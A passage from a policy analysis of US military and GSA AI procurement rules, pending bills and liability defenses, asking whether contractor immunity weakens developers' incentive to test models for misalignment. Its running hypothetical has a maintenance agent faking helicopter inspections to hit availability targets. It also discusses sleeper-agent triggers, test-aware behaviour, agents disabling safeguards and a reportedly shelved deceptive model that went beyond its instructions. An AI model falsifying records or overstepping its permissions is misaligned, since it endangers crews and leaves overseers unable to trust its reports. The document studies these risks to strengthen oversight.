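1. The first is an internal memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses what information to request.
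2. The second is wording for the solicitation, which tells bidders what documents they have to provide.
3. The third is contract language that buyers can put in the statement of work.

Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so a careful buyer could ask for tests of whether an agent falsifies records under pressure. A buyer in a hurry could ask for only a usage policy and a system card. Because the templates implement the two principles, a buyer who simply filled them in might not consider sabotage.

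The guidance also notes that the amount of information depends on a vendor's place in the supply chain. Vought's memo adds that an agency buying through another company may depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. In the helicopter case, the Army could ask the integrator for the developer's test results and learn that the integrator never received them.

Hegseth separately told the Pentagon's AI office in January to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying models. An R Street Institute article, *Tech leader*, quotes a critic who asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Those questions often have no agreed answer to score a model against, so a model's objectivity on them is much harder to check than whether an agent completed an inspection.

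### A civilian benchmark from the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 writing an AI clause for the contracts it runs on behalf of other agencies. It was responding to many of the same White House policies as the Pentagon, but its clause gives the government stronger rights to test models and be told about changes than the Pentagon's templates do.

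GSA issued the first draft of its AI data-safeguarding clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the revision GSA published on June 17. The final text took effect on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it is a "class deviation", a departure from existing procurement rules that GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking.

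| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that contractors provide or use on covered contracts | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLMs that the government is buying, including document and productivity tools |
| Truthfulness | Commercial efforts to ensure truthful and neutral output | A duty to ensure it | Reasonable efforts toward accurate answers |
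| Government tests | At any time, using the government's own benchmarks | The same, but the government must reveal the benchmarks if it penalizes a supplier for bias | The government keeps a right to run automated tests |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days, with more flexibility in emergencies | Notice of material changes within seven days |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
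| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the order |

The March draft would have banned refusals based on a supplier's own policies, but the ban expressly did not require retraining or changes to a model's weights. Developers would more likely have had to change the filters and instructions around the model. GSA dropped the ban in June, along with the license for any lawful government purpose.

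The seven-day notice is the most useful part of the clause for finding misalignment. A supplier must tell the government about a change that materially weakens the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" or makes its outputs less truthful. If an update made an agent more likely to invent inspections, a supplier that identified the problem would have to report it. But the duty covers only changes, so it would not apply to a model that had invented inspections from the beginning.

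The March draft would also have given agencies time to test new versions. Suppliers would have had to make reasonable efforts to offer a major new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or a minor version for at least 15. An agency could then have run the same tasks on both versions and compared their honesty before switching.

Another provision would have required suppliers to provide, on request, existing documents on subjects including a model's limitations and "truthfulness concerns". In June, GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer might claim that its failed internal tests were trade secrets, although the agency would often need them more than a published model card.

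Both drafts required systems to summarize their intermediate steps, including any work they did as agents. This would help an agency trace an honest mistake. But a model that wrote the false entry could repeat the lie in its summary. Records from a separate system, such as a log of which mechanic opened which panel, would be better evidence.

Most public criticism was about other matters. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organizations in asking GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" terms, which they considered poorly defined. The October clause mostly dropped that label and the ban on partisan judgments. Industry objected to having to police every company in a supply chain. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA moved toward that position.

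According to Will, the final clause's duties extend to subcontractors only if they handle government data. That limit makes sense for privacy but less sense for misalignment, which usually comes from a model's training. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to an integrator, which runs the model on its own servers. The developer never sees government data, so it may owe the agency nothing under the clause, even though it knows the most about the model's faults. The integrator would remain responsible. It must use best efforts to vet subcontractors and must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes.

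### Pending bills

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would go further than any of these rules in making suppliers report misbehavior by their models. Within 180 days of its passage, the Pentagon would have to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights and training, as well as past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without a prompt.

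Vincent describes three deadlines that would apply after the first report. Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete, so a company that knowingly made a false certification could face penalties for false statements.

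The seven days would begin when the developer discovered that the problem was material, so it could spend weeks investigating a strange test result before deciding that it mattered. Some delay is reasonable, since many odd results come from errors in the test, but regulators would need to say when an investigation has gone on too long.

The $100 million threshold could also make it unclear which companies the rules cover. For the 2025 awards, a company's duties might depend on whether the Pentagon counted the award's ceiling or only the amount it had ordered. A developer that sold to the military only through an integrator might have no qualifying agreement of its own. If the rules did cover the developer in the helicopter case, a timely report about false inspections could warn the Army before the crash and would also help the developer meet the warning condition of the *Boyle* defense.

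Another Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, dates from June. In the House, a subcommittee's proposals for the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act focus partly on the military's capacity to test. The House Armed Services Committee print would create a central repository of testing facilities and other assets, authorize regional testing hubs, and expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring on weapons platforms. Better facilities would help testers but would not give them a supplier's internal test results.

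### The White House accord

Six companies have made broader promises outside procurement law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

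The accord could cover misalignment in models the military uses, because an auditor might examine how a company tests every model it trains. But its commitments are voluntary, and the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until the standards are set, it is unclear whether an auditor would review a few failed deception tests in detail or just confirm that the company had a procedure for running such tests.

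The accord also leaves out some important military suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection all agreed in May to deploy AI on classified networks, but none is among the six. Palantir, which builds the Maven system, is not among them either. An auditor at OpenAI could examine a model thoroughly without seeing the instructions an integrator had given it.

### Deception, sabotage and hidden aims

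The helicopter in the hypothetical case could crash without anyone breaking these rules. The developer could have protected its model from hackers, trained it to answer political questions neutrally and given the Army an accurate system card. Those steps would not show the Army whether the agent would fake an inspection when its unit wanted more aircraft available.

The software instruction comes closest, because it requires benchmarks before deployment and monitoring afterwards. But the Army would choose the benchmarks, and it might well measure how many aircraft were available and how quickly the agent produced a schedule. The agent would have done well on both by cheating. To catch this, somebody would have to think of comparing the agent's entries with evidence that a mechanic had examined the part.

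The rules also do not specifically require testers to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. GSA's right to test models in use helps because the government can do so without warning. But standard questions may not closely resemble a maintenance unit's daily work. A better test would copy the unit's real tasks and give the agent a reason to cheat.

Suppliers can often meet their disclosure duties with documents they already have for other customers. These may leave out failed tests, employees' concerns and incidents during training. M-26-04 lets an agency ask for honesty scores, but a score for answering questions is weak evidence of whether a model will falsify a log. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require more information about past misconduct.

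Rules about insiders and intruders also do not cover sabotage by a model well. An agent that disables a safeguard may already have permission to change the system, so controls designed to keep out intruders will not stop it. Limiting the agent's permissions can reduce the damage. If the maintenance agent could only propose that an inspection was complete, and a mechanic had to record it, the Army could prevent this particular deception without knowing the model's aims.

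Hidden aims are the hardest to test for. Khlaaf warned DefenseScoop about "sleeper agents", harmful behaviors in commercial models that appear only in particular circumstances. Testers who do not know the trigger may never see the behavior, however many ordinary tasks they run. Shanahan thought the government could do much more if it had a model's weights, which would let its experts examine the model's internal workings and retrain copies to draw out concealed behavior. These methods are imperfect, and sharing weights makes theft more likely. But without the weights, the government depends on the developer to do this work and report what it finds.

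## Whether legal protection weakens the incentive to test for misalignment

The government depends on developers to look for misalignment in their own models, so their incentive to look matters. The usual worry is that a company will spend less on preventing accidents if it does not have to pay for them. A simple economic model supports this worry but also shows why a company might keep testing anyway.

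### The cost of testing and the cost of harm

In the standard model of deterrence, a developer chooses how much to spend on testing, x, so as to make this total as small as possible:

x + (1 − s) · p(x) · H

H is the cost of a possible harm in dollars, and p(x) is the chance that it happens if the developer spends x, which falls as x rises. Legal protection removes a share s of liability, ranging from 0 for a company with no defense to 1 for a company that can never lose a lawsuit.

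In an invented example, a flaw in a model has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The developer could cut that chance to 2% by spending $20 million to find and fix part of the problem.

| Situation | Expected liability without testing | Expected liability with testing | Saving | Is it worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |
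| Protection removes 60% | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million | No |
| Protection removes 60%, but the flaw also exposes the developer to $400 million in commercial claims | $40 million | $16 million | $24 million | Yes |

The test costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society in every row. In the second row, the developer skips it because most of the harm it would prevent falls on people the developer will never have to pay. In this example, testing stops being worthwhile for the developer once protection removes more than a third of its liability. In the third row, the developer again has an incentive to test because commercial customers can sue over the same flaw, and no government defense covers their claims.

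The 60% figure makes more sense as a company's guess about how often its defenses would succeed than as a reduction in each judgment, which courts do not usually make. For the false inspection record in the helicopter case, that guess should be fairly low if the developer sold a standard model, since the Army never chose the feature that caused the crash. It should be much higher for a model that recommends targets to an officer. Secrecy also lowers the liability a company expects, because the company will not pay for a harm that nobody traces to its model.

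Limited wealth also works like legal protection, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. Spending $10 million on safety would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million would cut it to 0.5%, and $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the most expensive program would be by far the best choice. But because it can lose only $5 billion, the cheapest program costs it $60 million a year in spending and expected liability, compared with $205 million for the most expensive, so it buys the cheapest.

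Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law reduces this problem, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of owing nothing. Under strict liability, extra care would not reduce what the developer owed once a catastrophe had happened.

### What a developer gains by not looking

In the model, protection does not depend on whether the developer tests. Under *Boyle* it may, because to be protected a supplier must warn the government about dangers that only the supplier knows of. That condition can either encourage or discourage testing.

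Suppose again that the developer has 60% protection and no commercial customers. If it never tests, it expects to pay $20 million. If it tests, fixes what it can and reports the rest, it pays $28 million, including the cost of the tests. If it finds the danger but neither fixes nor reports it, it loses the defense and expects to pay $70 million. Never testing is therefore the cheapest choice. Reporting could cost the developer even more than these figures show, because the Army might cancel the order.

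But a developer that doesn't test may not keep 60% protection. It also has to show that officials considered the feature that caused the harm, which is hard to do if nobody looked into the danger. If a developer that never tested had only 20% protection, and one that reported its results and got the Army to accept the remaining risk had 90%, not testing would cost $40 million and testing and reporting would cost $22 million.

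The case law suggests that informed government approval gives contractors strong protection. General Dynamics won the F-16 case largely because the Air Force knew about the chafing wires and kept buying the plane. 3M lost its defense, and the Army had never seen the company's most damaging test results.

If the government tests the right feature badly, it could discourage private testing more than if it had not tested at all. Suppose the Army asks the agent to complete 500 routine maintenance tasks, finds no false entries and approves it. The developer now has evidence that officials considered honesty and chose this model. If the developer ran a harder test, in which the agent was under pressure to keep aircraft flying, the developer might only discover something it had to report.

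The False Claims Act does little to close this gap, because a company that ran no test and made no claim about the result has usually not defrauded anyone.

### Test results as evidence

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives even companies with no special protection a reason not to study the dangers of their products. Such research creates documents that the lawyers of injured people can later demand. The documents may help prove that the product caused the injury, and may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that has already found something troubling therefore has a reason not to investigate further.

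This can outweigh the ordinary deterrent effect of liability. In the invented example, suppose the test records would add $600 million in punitive damages if the remaining 2% risk came true. That adds $12 million a year to the developer's expected costs and reduces the saving from testing to $18 million. The developer would then prefer not to test, even without legal protection.

The same problem has long affected makers of toxic substances. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be worse for AI, because AI developers face much less regulatory pressure than many other manufacturers to test their products and disclose the dangers. Society also depends unusually heavily on these few companies to discover what their models might do. The argument concerns what a rational, self-interested company would do. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies have other motives too, but sees no reason to assume that they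 are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

The best reply is that test records can also help a defendant, because thorough testing is good evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case. If the records in the example halved the developer's chance of losing, testing would save it $40 million instead of $30 million. OpenAI has cited its testing in its defense in *Raine*. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

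A developer that skipped its tests has no such record to show a jury, but it may benefit from uncertainty about what the tests would have found. In a negligence suit, the family has to prove that the lack of testing caused the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be too hard with models that nobody can fully explain, and he proposes making developers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when a company was clearly careless. A federal appeals court reasoned in 1998 that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

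Strict liability would not remove the fear of creating evidence either. Victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm, and proof of bad conduct would still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If a criminal later uses the published model in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to prove which model was used, whereas a model that runs on the developer's servers leaves a log. Publishing the weights is the riskier choice, but it makes liability less likely. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least hold that choice against the company.

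Lawsuits can also reveal dangers that companies have kept to themselves. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start car recalls. So even if the threat of a lawsuit discourages some testing inside a company, the lawsuit may reveal some of what the company already knew.

The *Boyle* and *Yearsley* defenses can weaken a developer's incentive to test for misalignment, because they can reduce what it saves by testing while doing little to reduce its fear that the records will be used against it in court. Contractor immunity would more plausibly encourage testing if it kept developers out of court altogether, but neither defense does this. Under *Boyle*, the developer has to prove that it warned the government about what it knew, so its test results are relevant evidence even in a case that it wins. *Yearsley* does not spare a contractor from trial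 either, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *GEO*.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Measuring how liability affects safety is difficult because makers and users usually change their behavior at the same time. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) gets around this by using the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended product liability claims against manufacturers of small aircraft, those with fewer than 20 seats, once a plane was 18 years old. The manufacturers had designed and built these planes long before the Act, so it could not change how carefully they had done so. Any sudden change in safety had to come from the owners and pilots.

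Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from federal records covering 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they deliberately included many planes that had been in one and weighted the results to correct for this. They then compared planes above and below the age limit before and after the law, allowing for differences between models and for the general effects of age. Losing the right to sue was associated with an 11% fall in the probability of an accident. In a separate comparison, they followed planes that turned 18 after the law passed and found a fall of almost the same size.

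They also checked whether something else about 18-year-old planes explained the result. When they analyzed the data as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a 15% fall, but it was not statistically significant. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the later published version's figure of 13.6%.

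Helland and Tabarrok favor moral hazard as the explanation, meaning the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Owners who could no longer expect damages from the manufacturer had more reason to avoid a crash. They flew far less at night, when flying is more dangerous, and kept about 5% fewer of their planes in active use. Evidence that they flew fewer hours overall was weak. In a year like 1993, the 11% reduction would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths.

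The study held the manufacturers' care fixed on purpose, so it is not evidence that AI developers would stay careful under legal protection. In Helland and Tabarrok's formal model, reducing the manufacturer's share of the loss makes the manufacturer spend less on safety and the user spend more, and total accidents could rise or fall. A frontier developer resembles a manufacturer that is still designing the plane, since it trains new models and updates old ones every few months.

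The result may be more relevant to the military units that use AI than to its suppliers. If suppliers are hard to sue, a unit might check its agent's work more carefully, just as pilots took more care with their planes. I doubt the effect would be large.

Private pilots decide when to fly and risk their own lives and money. In a military unit, the commander who wants more aircraft available may not be on board, and the crew usually cannot refuse to fly or examine the model.

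### Safer products that nobody buys

Liability can also make people less safe by keeping new products off the market. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) studied small aircraft in the years before the 1994 law. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which the study blames for a 90% drop in sales of new planes. Owners kept flying old ones, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

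Liability probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in sales, since a recession and high interest rates hit the industry in the same period. But the same mechanism could apply to AI. If the threat of lawsuits led developers to withhold new models from the military, units might keep using older ones with known faults. This would be a loss only if the new models were safer. Newer aircraft are usually safer than older ones, but a more capable AI model may be better at deceiving its users.

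Makers of medical devices and vaccines also received legal protection, along with outside review of their products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Congress had already limited suits against vaccine makers in 1986, though regulators still had to approve the vaccines. It also set up a program to compensate injured people, funded by a tax on each dose.

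These makers had to produce safety evidence before they could sell anything, whatever the courts did later. Even if they stayed just as careful after gaining protection, AI developers might not, because no US regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release.

### Reputation, regulators and rivals

Damages are only part of what a developer can lose. Ramakrishnan quotes a survey of the evidence which reports that the reputational harm from lawsuits often deters companies more than the money they have to pay. Most of a frontier developer's customers are outside the military, and news that its model falsified safety records could drive many of them away, even if *Boyle* defeated every claim by the victims' families. Reputation is a weaker motive for testing models used on classified networks, because customers may never hear about failures there.

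Public exposure can affect a company quickly. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow its AI development after its agents had attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to TechSpot, the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI said that the attacks had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the slowdown was due to political pressure and how much to alarm at the attacks, but neither motive depends on the outcome of a lawsuit.

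Regulation gives developers another reason to test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it covers risks including loss of control. These rules apply to a developer's commercial models whatever protection it has as a military supplier. But California's penalty for a violation would be too small on its own to persuade the developer in the invented example to spend $20 million.

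Competition weakens the incentive to test, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Common standards would reduce this pressure, and OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary ones, with or without government support. Such standards could also strengthen the incentive to test that negligence law creates, since a jury could compare a developer's tests with those its competitors run.

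### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a developer giving something up because of misalignment. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and that OpenAI shelved it after researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

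OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The maintenance agent in the helicopter case had similar faults.

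Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a strong product to sell.

The episode shows that a developer with military contracts will sometimes look for deception, find it and hold back a model. It fits the third row of the invented example, because a deceptive ChatGPT would have exposed OpenAI to claims and lost it business worldwide. The episode does not show how much the fear of lawsuits mattered, since OpenAI's public explanation was about safety, or what the company would have done with a model built only for the military.

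A developer's caution in the commercial market can still protect military users when they get the same model as everyone else. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so that deadline does not apply to a model the developer never releases.

### Customers who want fewer refusals

That benefit shrinks when the military orders its own version. Commercial customers never use the altered model, so they cannot sue or switch suppliers over flaws that the alteration introduced. In the invented example, the developer would be back in the second row, where it does not test. Altered models are also the most likely to qualify for the *Boyle* defense. The developer's legal protection may therefore be strongest for the models that commercial customers give it the least reason to test.

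An officer can reasonably object to a model that refuses lawful work and still want the developer to test whether the model reports that work honestly. But the officer will notice a refusal at once, while a false record may go unnoticed for months. A developer that wants to please this customer will therefore put its effort into reducing refusals.

Developers may also worry about how the military will use what they disclose. Anthropic cited Claude's unreliability to justify limits on its use, and the Pentagon later labeled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was over the limits, not the admission of unreliability, but another supplier could still conclude that saying little about its model's weaknesses is safer.

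In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise the separate problem that AI companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In the nuclear industry, engineers measured the risks, but elected officials and regulators helped decide which ones the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China has replaced this kind of judgment in military AI and is leading to a "race to the bottom".

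Their argument matters here because a developer can test extensively and still set an easy pass mark. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, since the company set a standard and enforced it to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI chose that standard itself, and its framework allows it to change its requirements in response to a rival.

### How contractors responded to greater exposure in 2026

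If liability encourages care, contractors should have become more careful after the Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling in *Hencely*, which made it easier to sue companies that work in war zones. It is too early to measure whether they have. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) five days after the decision discussed prices, indemnities and defenses, but none mentioned extra testing or supervision.

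David Panzer, who represents government contractors, expected companies to ask the government for indemnities. He thought that companies without indemnities or other protection would have to raise their prices to cover the risk. Robert Wagman, another lawyer, said the decision "does not change anything", because contractors can still claim immunity in certain cases. Alex Sarria thought the new test was unworkable because the military asks contractors to support almost every part of a mission but does not always tell them how.

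These comments are weak evidence about safety because reporters had asked lawyers about legal risk. An engineer at the same companies might have talked about better supervision. The ruling could also improve disclosure indirectly. As Bloomberg Law explains, a contractor now has to connect the disputed conduct to something the military wanted, so a careful AI supplier might ask officials to approve specific behavior. To get a useful approval, the supplier would have to tell them how the model behaves.

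A higher price agreed in advance preserves the developer's incentive to test, but an indemnity for the full liability removes it. Suppose the developer in the invented example has no legal protection and adds $50 million a year to its price to cover its expected liability. If it then spends $20 million on testing, and this reduces its expected liability to $20 million, it keeps the remaining $10 million. Under the indemnity, the government pays the judgments, so the developer saves nothing by preventing them.

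## Proposals to make protection depend on testing

The government could keep an indemnity from discouraging testing by granting it only to developers that have already tested their models well. Congress or the Pentagon could attach similar conditions to other kinds of legal protection. None of the proposals below is law. Scholars and advocacy groups have developed several of them for AI in general, but few have adapted them to military suppliers.

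### A duty of reasonable testing

Congress could extend *Boyle*'s warning condition from dangers the supplier knew about to those that reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer that never tested whether its maintenance agent reported inspections that had not happened could then lose the defense, even if it did not know about the problem.

No current bill appears to make the contractor defense depend on testing. In the closest proposals, Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who lose a suit pay extra damages if they had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired credible outside evaluators. Another suggestion is to penalize a developer for a catastrophe that a comparable company's existing precaution might have prevented. But these penalties apply only to a developer that loses, so they would not affect one that wins under *Boyle* unless testing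 were a condition of the defense itself.

The main objection is that "reasonable testing" is vague. After a crash, the families' lawyers can always name a test that would have caught the fault, and no developer can run every test. Skubisz-Gonzalez writes that one benefit of the present defense is avoiding costly litigation and discovery, but a dispute over testing would usually require both. Suppliers might then charge more or turn down military work.

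Juries already decide in ordinary negligence cases whether a company tested enough. A statute could narrow the question to whether the developer ran the tests that comparable developers were running at the time, on tasks like those in the contract. The Pentagon's method for assessing models, due in June 2027, could supply a minimum list of tests. A developer could still be protected after skipping a needed test if the whole industry had skipped it too.

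### Official approval in return for test evidence

The SAFETY Act already gives sellers of anti-terrorism technology legal protection in return for evidence about their products. Congress could create a similar process for the AI that agencies buy. A developer would submit its test results, including the bad ones, and officials would approve a particular version for a particular use. To address misalignment, officials would need results from realistic tasks in which the model could gain something by lying. A developer that withheld a bad result would lose its protection.

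Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version for frontier AI generally. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, has promoted a similar idea at the state level. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary testing panels, but it stalled in 2025, and Fathom planned a revised version for 2026. Protection limited to misuse would not cover the helicopter crash, because the unit used the agent for its intended purpose.

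The evaluators might not be independent enough to justify this protection. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded and largely staff many of the leading outside testing groups. Many of these people probably still have a financial stake in their old employers, and the groups depend on the developers for access to models. A lenient evaluator could therefore give a dangerous model near-immunity.

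The law could reduce this risk by giving evaluators a right of access and having the government choose and pay them. It could also copy the SAFETY Act's lower level of protection, which caps damages at the insured amount, so that victims would still recover something if the evaluators made a mistake. Speed would remain a problem, because Homeland Security can take 135 days to review an application and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

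### The helicopter case under both rules

A testing duty would matter most if the Army had ordered an altered model, since the *Boyle* defense is already weak for the standard model. Suppose the Army reviewed and approved changes that made the agent stop less often for permission, and the developer never tested whether they also made it falsify records. Today the developer could truthfully say that it knew of no danger to report. Under a testing duty, the families could show that a simple test, in which the agent faced overdue inspections and a target for available aircraft, would have exposed the false entries. The defense would then fail, though the families would still have to prove their claim under state law.

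Official approval could leave the families worse off than they are now. If the developer submitted honest results and the tests missed the problem, a presumption like the one in the SAFETY Act would probably defeat the families' claims. They would do better under a rule that only capped damages.

How these proposals affect testing depends on how much protection the developer has without testing. In the earlier hypothetical example, testing costs $20 million and cuts the expected harm from $50 million to $20 million a year, while the existing defense removes 60% of liability. The table adds the assumption that official approval would remove 90%.

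| Rule | Developer's cost without testing | Developer's cost with testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $20 million | $28 million | Not testing |
| Testing duty added to the defense | $50 million | $28 million | Testing |
| Voluntary approval, existing defense unchanged | $20 million | $22 million | Not testing |
| Approval as the only source of protection | $50 million | $22 million | Testing |

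Voluntary approval fails here because the developer already gets most of the protection it wants without testing. Even if approval gave complete protection, the developer would only break even. A developer with a weak defense, such as one selling a standard model, would have more reason to seek approval.

The figure for the testing duty assumes that a court would always hold the missing test against the developer. If the developer put that chance below about 27%, not testing would still be cheaper, so a vague duty might change little.

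### Indemnity after an independent evaluation

Agency heads can already refuse to indemnify a contractor, so the Pentagon could probably require an independent evaluation before granting indemnity, without waiting for Congress. Evaluators would test the exact version of the AI model on the military unit's own tasks, and the indemnity would cover only the risks they had examined.

Making the developer pay the first part of each judgment would also give it a reason to test, but only if that part were large. In the invented example, testing lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by three percentage points, so on average it saves the developer 3% of the amount it would have to pay. That saving exceeds the $20 million cost of testing only if the developer has to pay more than about the first $667 million. Ending the indemnity with each major update would be more practical, because the developer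 would have to pass a new evaluation to get it back.

Military buyers would object that evaluations delay useful models. To limit the delay, an agency could let units use a new model for low-risk work, without an indemnity, during the evaluation. The developer could also give evaluators access before the public release.

### Compulsory insurance

Congress could require the developer of any model the military uses to carry a set amount of insurance for injuries to third parties. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, has proposed compulsory insurance for advanced AI in general. An insurer with access to test results could charge a careful developer less, and victims could collect even if the developer ran out of money.

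Ramakrishnan argues that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Insurance large enough to cover the judgment would reduce that temptation.

Compulsory insurance would do little to encourage testing if the *Boyle* defense still defeated most claims, because an insurer that expects to pay nothing has little reason to ask for test results. The insurance requirement would work better alongside a duty to test.

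Developers may be unable to buy insurance. Insurers already exclude some AI risks and have few past claims to base prices on. Congress could start with a modest amount of private coverage and have an industry pool or the government cover larger losses, much as it did for nuclear power. If the government covered the larger losses, taxpayers would again bear them, so the price it charged each developer would need to reflect that developer's testing.

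### A fund for victims without a claim

A compensation fund could pay people whose claims fail because the government or its supplier is immune. Claimants would have to show that the AI system contributed to their injury, but not that anyone was careless. A levy on military AI contracts could finance the fund, just as a tax on vaccine doses finances compensation for people injured by vaccines.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model law on frontier AI that would require independent certification of models and provide compensation to innocent parties when the government intervenes in an AI emergency. A fund for the foreign civilian's family would also have to cover injuries from ordinary military use.

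A flat levy would give developers no reason to test. The fund could charge a supplier more after a preventable accident and less after a good independent evaluation. Critics might say that any such fund makes immunity easier to tolerate, but that objection is weaker here than for a fund that replaces lawsuits. These victims have already lost their claims, so paying them does not reduce the supplier's risk of being sued.

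Persuading Congress to pay may be harder, particularly for foreigners injured in war. Claimants would also need evidence that a model was involved, as the Minab families would today. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine the military's logs on their behalf.

### Bills in Congress

Most of the current proposals concern AI generally, not government contractors.

| Proposal | Main effect | Status in late 2026 | Government use |
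|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use AI | Introduced in 2025 | Only some, such as an Army doctor's work |
| AI LEAD Act | A federal right to sue developers and deployers | Introduced in 2025 | Possibly |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | House draft, October | Possibly, but suppliers could probably still use *Boyle* |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 1 | Probably not the false inspection record |
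| FRONTIER Act | Outside assessments of developers and limits on state transparency laws | House bill from July | Probably, through duties on the developer |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar plan | A duty of care, power to block models, and override of state AI laws | No public text by mid-September | Unclear |
| Trump America AI Act | A duty of care and override of some state laws | Senate discussion draft, March | Unclear |

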